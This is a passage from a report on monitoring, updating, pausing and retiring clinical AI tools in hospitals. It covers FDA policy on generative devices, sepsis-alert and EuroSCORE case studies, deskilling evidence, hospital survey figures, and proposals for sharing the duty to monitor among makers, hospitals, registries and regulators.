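The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device before release if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards.

Innolitics argues strongly for this trade. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers the versions in use and the patients they are used on, and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with building and testing such devices, so it has a commercial interest, but its argument has some merit. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA thinks generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. A larger study before release would still leave most of those inputs and outputs untested.

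The main objection is that monitoring finds failures only after patients have been exposed to them. Suppose a device holds 10,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000. Reviewers must read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they read 100 a month, this takes 30 months, and by then about 300 patients will have received dangerous advice. If they read 3,000 in the first month, about 10 patients will have received it by the end of that month. Reviewing 3,000 realistic test conversations before release would give the same chance of finding the problem without exposing any patients, provided the tests included the situations in which the device fails.

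Monitoring can replace pre-release testing only for failures that the maker could not reasonably have anticipated, and only if enough monitoring happens early on. Any agreement to rely on monitoring in this way should specify how many conversations clinicians will review and how soon. A promise to monitor for drift would not be enough, because a device that was dangerous from the first day can remain just as dangerous without drifting.

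There are also reasons to doubt that the FDA will accept the trade. In April 2026 it refused a similar one for radiology AI and, according to Becker's Hospital Review, said that new devices still needed review even if similar ones had been cleared. Lenz adds that FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to resolve some uncertainty about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option in practice. She thinks the monitoring proposals may also require new legal powers. If the FDA could not enforce a monitoring plan, it would be giving up evidence without being able to ensure that the promised monitoring took place.

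A sensible compromise would depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. The FDA's paper ranks generative functions by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. Advice on treating poison ivy with hydrocortisone ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though the device only provides information. Accepting more uncertainty about the poison ivy advice would put few patients at serious risk, but a few weeks of undetected errors in the insulin advice could kill someone.

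### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Many organisations want oversight to be proportionate to risk. The AMA, which represents US doctors, has called for this, and so has the telehealth group ATA Action, in a letter listed by Targeted News Service. They agree less on how to measure risk and who should be responsible for it.

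The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the FDA's two scales to decide how much evidence and monitoring a device needs, but opposes using them to decide automatically which kind of review applies. The Chamber worries that sharp boundaries would lead makers to design products around the categories instead of the risk. It also wants tests of specific tasks instead of a general assessment of "competency", and examples of when results from shadow mode would be sufficient.

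In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold makers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This is true of the model's design and of tests that need thousands of cases, but less so of performance at a particular hospital, where the maker may have no access to patients' records or outcomes.

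Comments on an earlier FDA request about measuring how AI devices perform in real use were similarly divided. Healthcare Dive reported that patients asked for stronger reporting after release, while device companies wanted the agency to use its existing rules. The AHA suggested that detailed monitoring plans could speed up clearance, which is close to the trade the FDA has now raised. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. If she is right, the FDA would need to see monitoring work in practice before accepting it as a substitute for earlier evidence.

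### Testing a new version locally

In the 2024 joint statement by Brady and colleagues, five radiology societies say that a hospital cannot assume a new version's reported benefits will hold locally. One of the five, the American College of Radiology, reports that it also stressed local acceptance testing and governance in its comments on the earlier FDA request. In May 2026 its council approved its first practice parameter (a formal statement of recommended practice) for imaging AI, according to The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* (2026).

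An example supports the societies' position. Suppose a maker correctly reports that an update raises sensitivity by 5 points across all its customers. Sensitivity rises 8 points on newer scanners, which produce 70% of the scans, but falls 2 points on older ones. A hospital with only older scanners would be better off with the old version. A regulator could still approve the update after a thorough review, because the average patient benefits.

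A local test doesn't have to repeat the maker's study. A proportionate one could have four steps:

1. Read the maker's description of the change and its results for similar patients and equipment.
2. Run both versions on the same saved records, and compare missing inputs, the spread of scores and the number of alerts.
3. Have clinicians label the records on which the versions disagree.
4. Run the new version briefly in shadow mode to check the live data feed.

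A minor correction to the code needs only the first two steps, which should show whether the correction has changed any scores. A retrained model needs all four. If the new version covers a new group of patients or has a new purpose, the hospital should validate it as it would a new tool.

The second step needs no labels and would catch some of the most damaging problems. For example, a clinic that ran versions 6 and 7 of CAD4TB on a few hundred old X-rays would see that its threshold of 40 flagged far fewer people with version 7.

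Labelling only the cases where the two versions disagree avoids most of the work in the third step. Suppose the example hospital runs both versions of its sepsis alert on six months of records, covering 6,000 patients, about 300 of whom have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new version alerts | 24 | 100 | 124 |
| Only the old version alerts | 9 | 70 | 79 |
| Total to review | 33 | 170 | 203 |

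Reviewing the 203 records takes about 34 hours at ten minutes each. The new version finds 15 more cases and raises 30 more false alarms. At the 10% threshold, this is equivalent to about 12 more cases with no extra false alarms. Sensitivity rises by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 9 points, so the hospital has reasonable evidence that the update helps. Reviewers should judge whether each patient already had a serious infection when the alert would have fired, to limit the effect of feedback from the old version's alerts.

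The hospital should also break down the disagreements by ward, scanner and patient group. If six of the nine cases that only the old version found came from one ward, staff would need to investigate before the release, even though the total had improved. One possible cause is a test that the ward reports in a different format.

At a hospital a tenth the size, the versions would disagree about only three or so septic patients in six months, too few to compare their accuracy. The hospital can still check the data feed and the number of alerts itself. For the labelled comparison, pooling the cases where the versions disagree with those from hospitals that have similar patients and equipment would be better than relying on the maker's average.

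## Pausing and retiring a tool

If no update restores a tool's accuracy, or a new version fails its local test, the hospital has to decide whether to keep using the tool. It has four alternatives to leaving the tool as it is.

| Response | What changes | Typical reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The tool goes off for everyone until staff find the cause | Accuracy drops suddenly, or a data feed breaks |
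| Restriction | The tool stays on for some patients only | Accuracy has fallen in one group or on one type of scanner |
| Replacement | Another tool takes over the job | A better alternative exists, or the maker stops supporting the old tool |
| Withdrawal | The tool goes for good, with no successor | It has no effect on care, its purpose is obsolete, or it does net harm that no update can repair |

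Measuring accuracy would reveal only some of the reasons to retire a tool. Davis and colleagues point out that clinicians may notice a model is no longer useful even though its performance hasn't declined. When a maker ends support, the tool may still work well, but nobody will fix later faults. The hospital then needs to test a replacement while the old tool is still running.

### Whether a weaker tool is still worth having

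It is hard to decide whether to pause or retire a tool that has lost accuracy, because it may still do more good than harm. When sepsis became half as common in the hypothetical hospital, the alert went from producing 35 true and 65 false alerts per 1,000 patients to 17.5 true and about 67 false. The tool's net benefit, which weighs true alerts against false ones, depends on how many false alerts staff will accept for each true one.

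| False alerts accepted for each true one | Net true positives per 1,000, before | Net true positives per 1,000, after |
|---|---|---|
| Nine | 27.8 | 10.1 |
| Five | 22.0 | 4.2 |
| Three | 13.3 | −4.7 |

If staff accept nine false alerts for each true one, the alert still gains 17.5 − 67/9, or about 10 net true positives per 1,000 patients, and the hospital has a reason to keep it. If they accept only three, the net figure is 17.5 − 67/3, or about −5, and the hospital would do better without the alert. The break-even point is about 3.8 false alerts for each true one. Whether the same decline justifies retiring the alert therefore depends on how many false alerts staff will accept. The decision may differ between wards, since a false alert that leads to a blood test does less harm than one that leads to a course of strong antibiotics.

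The Epic Sepsis Model poses this problem even without drift. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12% in an independent validation. That is about seven false alerts for each true one, which staff who tolerate nine would accept but is far too many for staff who tolerate only three.

Staff who accept only three false alerts per true one can raise the alert threshold before withdrawing the tool. Their preference implies acting at a risk of 25%, but since sepsis became rarer, the alert has been firing at a true risk of about 5%. If a higher threshold leaves 12 true and 25 false alerts per 1,000, the net benefit is 12 − 25/3, or about 4 per 1,000, and the tool is worth using again.

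A positive net benefit is not enough reason to keep a tool if doctors would do nearly as well without it. In the earlier example, doctors find half of the septic patients themselves. If staff accept nine false alerts for each true one, the alert's advantage over doctors alone falls from about 7 net true positives a month to about 2 when sepsis becomes half as common. An advantage that small may not justify the cost of running and monitoring the alert.

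### Documented pauses and retirements

In the best-known case, the University of Michigan hospital's AI committee switched off Epic's sepsis alert model in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to spurious alerts that arose after the pandemic changed the hospital's patients and altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

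The published evidence for this explanation is thin, because Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct. They note that even accurate alerts might not have helped, because many hospitals designed their response for bacterial sepsis, not COVID-19. Either problem was a good reason to pause, so the committee did not have to establish which one it had before acting. Waiting for the surge to pass would not have worked quickly. Across the 24 hospitals in their study, 23% of patients were still triggering alerts five weeks after the first local COVID-19 case, compared with 9% before the pandemic.

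Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, while Wong and colleagues call the decision a pause. Neither group reports whether the hospital restarted the alerts or what evidence it would have required to do so.

UW Health, a large health system in Wisconsin, has published a rare count of retirements. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, list ten deployments, two retirements and one tool that the health system rejected before use. They define retirement as removing a tool that worked but is no longer needed, so the two retirements exclude any removals for errors or poor performance.

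One of the retired models predicted which days would be busy in an emergency department, so that managers could call in another doctor. As the average number of patients rose, the hospital increased its regular staffing until it no longer needed the call-in shift or the model. Monitoring the model's accuracy would not have revealed this change. UW Health could notice it because a small committee for each tool keeps meeting after release, on a schedule that suits the tool. But a hospital can't retire tools it doesn't know about, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that UW Health may not know about AI embedded in broader products.

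Research on retiring tools consists mostly of single cases like these. Neither Michigan nor UW Health reported in these papers what happened to patients after a tool was turned off, so there is little evidence on how to withdraw one safely.

### How better surgery overtook EuroSCORE

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. Its developers published it in 1999, using data on operations performed by the end of 1995, and hospitals around the world adopted it to assess patients and judge the quality of surgical units. As surgery improved, the tool increasingly overestimated risk. *Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery* covers 317,292 operations in England and Wales from April 2001 to March 2011. Over that period, patients became older and their average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, but hospital mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The ratio of observed to expected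 deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.37.

AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so the score still ranked patients well, but it had become misleading as a benchmark. In 2011, a surgical unit with an O:E ratio of 0.74 would have appeared to have about a quarter fewer deaths than expected, even though its ratio was twice the national figure.

In *EuroSCORE II*, Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012) built a replacement for two older versions of the score, using data from 22,381 operations at 154 hospitals in 43 countries. Mortality among these patients was 3.9%, whereas the older versions predicted 5.8% and 7.6%. In the quarter of patients set aside for testing, the new model predicted 3.95% mortality and actual mortality was 4.18%.

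The replacement, EuroSCORE II, has also become outdated. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, a Dutch study of 103,404 procedures, found that its quarterly ratios of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95. EuroSCORE II needs recalibration, according to EuroSCORE's own website, and a third version is in development.

Even the owner of a score cannot decide for every hospital when it has stopped being useful, because its accuracy varies between hospitals. EuroSCORE II overestimated deaths in the Netherlands but underestimated them at a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports 117 deaths at that centre, about two and a half times as many as the model predicted.

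A tool can also stay in use after it has been replaced. Royal Papworth Hospital, which curates EuroSCORE, still offers the original calculators alongside the newer one. Researchers may need them to compare results with older studies, but a surgeon who used one to advise a patient today could greatly overstate the risk.

### What withdrawal costs

Switching a tool off does not return a hospital to how it worked before. Clinicians may have lost the habit of looking for the problems the tool flagged, and managers may have dropped a second reader or an older screening rule. If so, patients could be worse off than if the hospital had never adopted the tool.

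The main evidence for loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The detector was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

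Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of examinations without AI (145 of 648) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

Because this was not a randomised comparison, something other than AI may explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could be responsible. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment did not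 account for. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the second period, below the original rate without AI.

The Polish study also measured performance while doctors were still using AI on other days. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of withdrawing AI. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they were using it and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

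| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. But the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, close to the one in Poland. AI had not helped these doctors, so they may have had little reason to depend on it. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, and they had also had many months to improve with practice.

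*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The risk is therefore uncertain, but a hospital can prepare for it cheaply. Suppose the invented hospital has 50 septic patients a month, and its nurses would normally find two thirds of them without an alert. If the hospital withdraws the alert, they miss about 17. If nurses on the surgical wards have come to depend on the alert and find only a third of their 20 cases, the total missed rises to about 23. Before turning the alert off, the hospital could restore its old screening rule, retrain those nurses and arrange extra checks for the first few weeks afterwards.

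### Who can stop a tool and who can restart it

Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a nonprofit that tracks problems with medical devices, advises hospitals to decide before introducing a tool who will have the authority to pause it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes between the decisions to override a tool immediately, suspend it across a unit, and return it to use.

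A sensible division of authority would let any clinician override the tool for one patient, let a senior person on duty suspend it, and let a committee decide when to restart it. The invented hospital would miss about one correct alert if the tool were suspended for a day, so it makes sense to let the senior person suspend it at night on a strong suspicion. Over a month it would miss 35, so the committee needs a deadline for its review. The maker can also stop a tool by ending access to it, and a recall can take a device out of use everywhere.

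Staff have to know that the tool is off, because a nurse who hasn't heard about the pause may take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe. Davis and colleagues noted the lack of guidance on supporting clinicians while a model is paused. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for clinicians to report concerns and telling them that someone has noted the report and, where appropriate, acted on it.

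Before restarting a tool, the committee should know what went wrong and see evidence that the repair worked. Running the tool in shadow mode during the pause can provide this evidence without the alerts influencing the results. At the invented hospital, this would take about six weeks. If the cause was a broken data feed, checking the repaired inputs may be enough, and waiting six weeks would needlessly withhold a useful alert.

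### Authorisations that expire

A hospital could also approve each tool for a fixed period and switch it off unless someone renews the approval. Otherwise, a tool stays on until somebody makes a case against it, and busy staff may never do so. To renew the approval, someone would have to check whether the tool still has a purpose, which would have caught the Wisconsin staffing model. An expiry date would also have helped with EuroSCORE, whose slow decline was visible for years. A five-year approval given in 1999 would have come up for renewal in 2004, when the score was already overestimating deaths in England and Wales.

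The main objection to fixed-term approval is that drift does not happen on a schedule. Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model went into use around December 2019. With a one-year approval, its first renewal would have come when everything looked normal, two months before the hospital extended the model to many more patients. The next would have come ten months after the extension. Vanderbilt's readmission score stayed stable for longer, and two annual renewals of it would have used staff time and changed nothing.

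Expiry also causes problems for small hospitals. A hospital with five sepsis cases a month needs more than two years to confirm even a moderate fall in sensitivity. It may lose a good alert for lack of data if the rule requires proof that the tool still works, but renewal becomes a formality if the rule accepts weak evidence. If a committee misses the renewal date, an automatic shutdown could remove a tool that clinicians depend on.

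No published study appears to compare expiring approvals with open-ended ones. The case for expiry is strongest when it serves as a backstop to monitoring, the approval lasts long enough to gather useful evidence, and any change in the tool's patients or purpose triggers an earlier review. A missed renewal should first go to a named person who can grant a short extension, so that the hospital can prepare its staff before the tool is switched off.

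## Who monitors and who pays

To monitor a clinical AI tool and act on the results, someone needs access to the model, records of what happened to patients, and the authority to order a repair. In the United States, these are divided among different organisations. The maker controls the model, and the hospital using it often can't change it. The hospital has the records of patients' outcomes, which the maker usually doesn't see. The FDA has power over makers, but it learns about devices in use mainly from incident reports, and it never reviews most models that hospitals build for themselves.

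### When a licence blocks the repair

When sepsis became half as common in the earlier example, a hospital that owned the model could have corrected every predicted risk by changing one number, the intercept. A hospital that licensed the model could work out the same correction from its own records, but its contract might forbid applying it. The hospital could then complain to the maker, raise the alert threshold if the software allows it, warn nurses that the displayed risks are too high, or switch the alert off.

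Some licences make detection harder too, as the American College of Surgeons' ban on automating its risk calculator does.

One reason for these limits is that if 500 hospitals each recalibrate a model, the maker has 500 versions to support. But a contract could keep the model locked and still give the hospital the raw predicted risks, the version number of the model that produced each one, and permission to apply an intercept correction in its own software. It could also set a deadline for the maker to respond to evidence that the model's performance has declined.

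Most hospitals with AI depend on outside suppliers. ONC, the US government's health IT office, found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 used models from their electronic health record supplier. Half used models they had developed themselves, often alongside purchased ones. Generative tools come from outside even more often. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 85% of hospitals with generative AI in 2025 had third-party tools and 29% had self-developed ones. They think "self-developed" mostly means a commercial model that the hospital has adapted, for example with its own prompts. Such a hospital can fix its prompts but still depends on the supplier to fix the model.

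### What US hospitals report

The main national figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly IT survey. The table gives ONC's results for hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024.

| Type of check | All or most models | Some or few models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after implementation | 58% | 20% | 18% |

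About 3% of hospitals said they did no monitoring after implementation. Another 18% didn't know, although the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT.

Seventy-nine percent of hospitals monitored at least some of their models, and 58.1% monitored all or most of them. Researchers have quoted the lower figure misleadingly. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, give it as the share of hospitals that monitored their models, without saying that this means all or most models. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, then cite it as evidence that only 58.1% did any monitoring.

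Conteh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Hwang and others, in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy and 51.4% did not assess bias. These figures look much worse than ONC's, but they may cover a different group of hospitals. The apparent preprint, *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals*, used 2023 data on 3,092 hospitals. ONC's analysis for that year included only 1,696 hospitals with predictive AI, so many of the 3,092 probably had no model to assess.

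Hospitals are checking more of their models for accuracy and bias, although the share that check any has barely changed. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The survey did not cover monitoring after implementation until 2024, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

The true level of monitoring is probably lower than the survey suggests. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and Huang and colleagues found that nonrespondents were more often small, rural and independent. Both analyses weight the answers to correct for such differences, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. A hospital that checks a model once a year can also truthfully report that it monitors the model. And these figures cover only predictive AI, while the share of hospitals using generative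 AI more than doubled in a year, to 77% in 2025.

Poorer hospitals are less likely to use AI and to check the AI they do use. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. ONC found that larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were also more likely to evaluate their models locally. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reports on an earlier study led by Paige Nong, which found more local evaluation at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that built their own models. Nong's team suggested that other hospitals may skip local evaluation because it costs money, they lack the skills, or they think it isn't required.

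Less information is available about makers. In the review that Dolin and colleagues cite, about 9% of FDA-registered tools had a surveillance plan. This figure leaves out any unpublished plans and doesn't show whether makers carry out the plans they have.

### The responsibility vacuum

For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts (ten clinical informaticists, three clinicians, three computer scientists and five specialists in law or ethics). Nearly all knew that models lose accuracy, and most could describe a specific failure, but they had usually learned of it by chance. One computer scientist had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

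Owens and colleagues use "responsibility vacuum" for a situation in which several professions help run AI but none claims the job of maintaining it. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic centre recalled that about five years earlier nobody there monitored anything, so the first rule was to check each model at least once a year. Another informaticist described looking at a tool "at some time point down the road" and comparing its performance with the published figures. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic institutions.

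This seems to conflict with the survey, in which only 3% of hospitals said no one was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. But 74% named more than one accountable group, and a quarter named four. If a committee, a department head and a senior executive are all accountable, each can assume that another is doing the work. IT staff, who are well placed to notice a broken data feed, were named least often, by 41% of hospitals.

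The interviews are better evidence of how the vacuum arises than of how common it is, because Owens and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, and everyone they interviewed did some academic research. Mayo Clinic and Stanford both have a structured plan, which nobody in the interviews had, but they are unusually wealthy, so their example is a poor guide to a rural hospital. One legal expert in the interviews expected that a model that works at a large academic centre would fail unnoticed at a community clinic in southern Idaho.

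### What monitoring costs

Most published cost figures are shares of budgets, not the price of monitoring a tool. In a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market research firm Black Book Research, the median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget on AI governance and safety (Advisory Board, 2025). The median was 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. At those rates, a small hospital with a tenth of a large system's IT quality or safety budget would spend about a thirtieth as much on AI governance and safety.

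The number of hospitals with some AI oversight has grown faster than the resources for it. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports that 70% of health system finance chiefs surveyed in 2025 said they had some AI governance process, up from 41% a year earlier. Only half had enough resources to implement AI tools, not counting the work of checking them for years afterwards.

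Small hospitals struggle with monitoring because much of the work, such as checking the data feed and reading the maker's update notes, takes them about as long as it takes a large hospital. If monitoring one tool takes roughly ten hours of staff time a month at $100 an hour, it costs about $12,000 a year. At that cost, a hospital with 12,000 admissions a year would pay $1 per admission, and one with 1,200 would pay $10. The smaller hospital would also learn less for its money because it has fewer cases.

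Hospitals that use AI reported an average of 9.4 uses in 2025, according to Richwine and colleagues. If monitoring each use took ten hours a month, monitoring all of them would take more than half of one full-time employee's working hours.

Hospitals have little financial incentive to monitor AI tools. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI policy and research, notes that many of these tools will not save hospitals money and that monitoring them properly can be costly. It recommends changing how insurers pay hospitals, to support both the adoption and the monitoring of effective tools. Payment would have to support both together, because a fee for each use alone would encourage hospitals to use a tool more, whether or not it still worked. Paying the fee only to hospitals that report the tool's results would give them a reason to check that it still works.

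### Why incident reports miss gradual decline

Regulators and safety organisations rely heavily on staff to report when a device causes or nearly causes harm. Reporting can work well for sudden, visible faults, such as an alert that fires for every patient or a scan with another patient's result attached, but it works badly for a slow loss of accuracy, because no single case looks like a malfunction.

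In a normal month, the invented sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 70% and misses 15 of 50 cases. If its sensitivity falls to 60%, it misses 20. A nurse who sees a missed case can't tell whether it is one of the usual 15 or one of the extra five. If staff report one in every 50 misses, the hospital goes from about four reports a year to about five, and nobody would notice the difference.

Pooling reports helps somewhat. Across 100 such hospitals, the same decline would raise the total from 360 to 480 reports a year. But the total would rise just as much if a news story made staff a third more likely to report, or if a third more hospitals installed the tool. To distinguish these explanations, an analyst needs to know which version the tool was running, how many patients it assessed and how many cases it caught. A report of one patient's harm doesn't include those totals.

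Recalls have a similar limit, because a maker or regulator recalls a device after finding something wrong with it. If a hospital's patients change, a static model may perform worse there while still working as designed. There may be no defect to find, and the maker may not know that performance has fallen. Few reports and no recalls are therefore weak evidence that a tool is still accurate.

The safety nonprofit ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network in August 2026 to capture and investigate AI errors in patient care (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). By November it had begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management. Investigation could make these reports more useful than a simple count. For example, if three hospitals reported odd results after the same update, ECRI could ask the maker what had changed.

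### Four places to put the duty

The main proposals give the duty to monitor to different organisations, each of which lacks something the job requires.

| Who has the duty | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Can repair the model for every customer | Has no outcomes unless hospitals send them |
| Hospital | Has the outcomes and can switch the tool off | May be unable to change the model, or have too few cases |
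| Shared registry | Can pool cases and compare hospitals | Cannot repair anything, and covers only its members |
| National body | Can compel makers or hospitals to act | Needs money, legal powers and a supply of data |

**Maker duties** are strongest in the European Union, where medical device rules already require makers to collect and review evidence on their products after sale. According to Conteh and colleagues, the AI Act also requires continued monitoring and incident reporting for high-risk systems, and gives duties to the organisations that use the tools as well as to makers. The EU has postponed these high-risk duties, so there is no evidence yet on how well they work. In the US, responsibility is spread among developers, vendors, hospitals and clinicians.

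A maker that must monitor its tool still needs outcome data from hospitals, and it has a commercial reason to interpret unclear results favourably. Requiring makers to monitor their tools would work better if hospitals had to supply that data and someone independent checked the analysis.

**Hospital duties** can come from accreditors and professional bodies. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has certification standards for health AI with five pillars. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that under the education and training pillar, an organisation must show that it trains staff on the AI tools they use. Training helps staff recognise and report odd results, but it can't reveal a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 60%. An accreditor could instead ask to see each tool's latest measured accuracy, its threshold for action and the name of the person who must respond. That would be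 harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but a small hospital might drop a useful tool to avoid the work.

**Shared registries** address the shortage of cases by pooling data across hospitals. The hospital with five septic patients a month needs 27 months to confirm a moderate decline, but ten such hospitals running the same version could confirm it together in under three. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI and the collaborative around Vanderbilt's dashboard are early attempts at this. But if mostly large academic hospitals join, a registry could report that a tool is stable while it fails in southern Idaho. The pooled average could also hide a decline at one hospital, so the registry has to report each hospital's results as well.

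**National surveillance** is the least developed of the four. In its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025), the FDA asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use, what triggers a closer look, how they respond when performance declines, and what barriers and incentives they have met. The agency was most interested in methods already used at scale in clinical care, and said it was not proposing any policy.

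AMIA (2025), the association of US medical informatics professionals, told the FDA that monitoring for drift should be standard practice. It asked for measures beyond accuracy, results for separate patient groups, records of every model update and data sharing between hospitals. For models that change after release, it suggested that something like the system for tracking drug side effects might be necessary. The FDA had asked what triggers a closer look, and AMIA said there should be triggers but did not suggest any. Its four-page letter does not discuss who would pay.

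In November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in real use, and that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. ECRI (2026) announced the award on 3 December as a contract "to monitor real-world performance", which sounds more advanced than the framework Schabacker described. If the hospitals that volunteer already monitor their tools well, the framework may not suit those that don't, so ECRI would do well to recruit some small hospitals.

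A workable arrangement could combine the four. Hospitals would send outcomes to a registry, the registry would analyse them independently, makers would have to respond to its findings, and the FDA or its European counterparts would enforce this. A registry that monitored one tool at 500 hospitals for $1 million a year would cost $2,000 per hospital, well below the $12,000 in the earlier calculation, although each hospital would still need to check its own data feed. Makers could pay the fee and pass it on in a price based on admissions, so small hospitals would pay less than large ones. None of the published work above tests such an arrangement.

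### Models built in academic centres

A hospital that builds its own model has access to the model and the outcomes, and has the authority to make repairs. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, wants Congress to create a separate framework for such models when academic medical centres develop and use them, so that the models are neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarises the proposal. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported it.

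The proposal follows earlier criticism of the FDA. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* argued in 2025 that classifying more analytical tools as medical devices could keep them out of patient record systems, where they are most useful. Device rules are particularly unsuited to a model that a hospital often retrains for its own patients.

UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* also comes from an academic centre, but it takes the opposite approach and recommends one system of oversight for all health AI tools, whether a record vendor, an AI company or a researcher built them. It gives the example of a sepsis model that performed poorly because it relied on orders for intravenous antibiotics, which doctors place only after they suspect an infection. A university team could make the same mistake, and its patients would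 need the same protection.

The case for separate rules is strongest if they replace review before release with a duty to monitor and publish results. Simply trusting academic centres would be unwise, since the people Owens and colleagues interviewed came mostly from such centres and described monitoring as improvised. The rules would also have to define what counts as building a model. A hospital that adds a prompt to a commercial language model cannot repair the underlying model, so the main reason for treating it differently no longer applies. Once a second hospital adopts a tool, the builder also no longer has all the outcome data.

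### Objections to compulsory monitoring

Paragon Health Institute (2025), a US think tank, argues that hospitals won't widely adopt surveillance that costs too much or burdens staff. The institute would concentrate AI-specific surveillance on devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and leave other devices to existing safety processes. Limited staff time should go where it prevents the most harm, but "unpredictable" is a poor test if it means that the same input can produce different outputs. The sepsis alert is predictable in that sense, yet after a change in the hospital's data it can still miss five more patients a month. It would be safer to rank tools by how much harm an undetected error could do and how likely their inputs or patients are to change.

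Liability is a harder objection, because it can give hospitals a reason not to monitor. Owens and colleagues argue that the lack of monitoring may be partly strategic, since courts do not always hold institutions liable for harms they claim not to have known about. Consider a hospital that records a fall in sensitivity but can't repair the model under its licence. If it keeps the alert on, the record is evidence against it, but switching the alert off could also harm patients if doctors alone would find fewer of the cases. A hospital that never measured sensitivity avoids this dilemma, although its patients are no safer.

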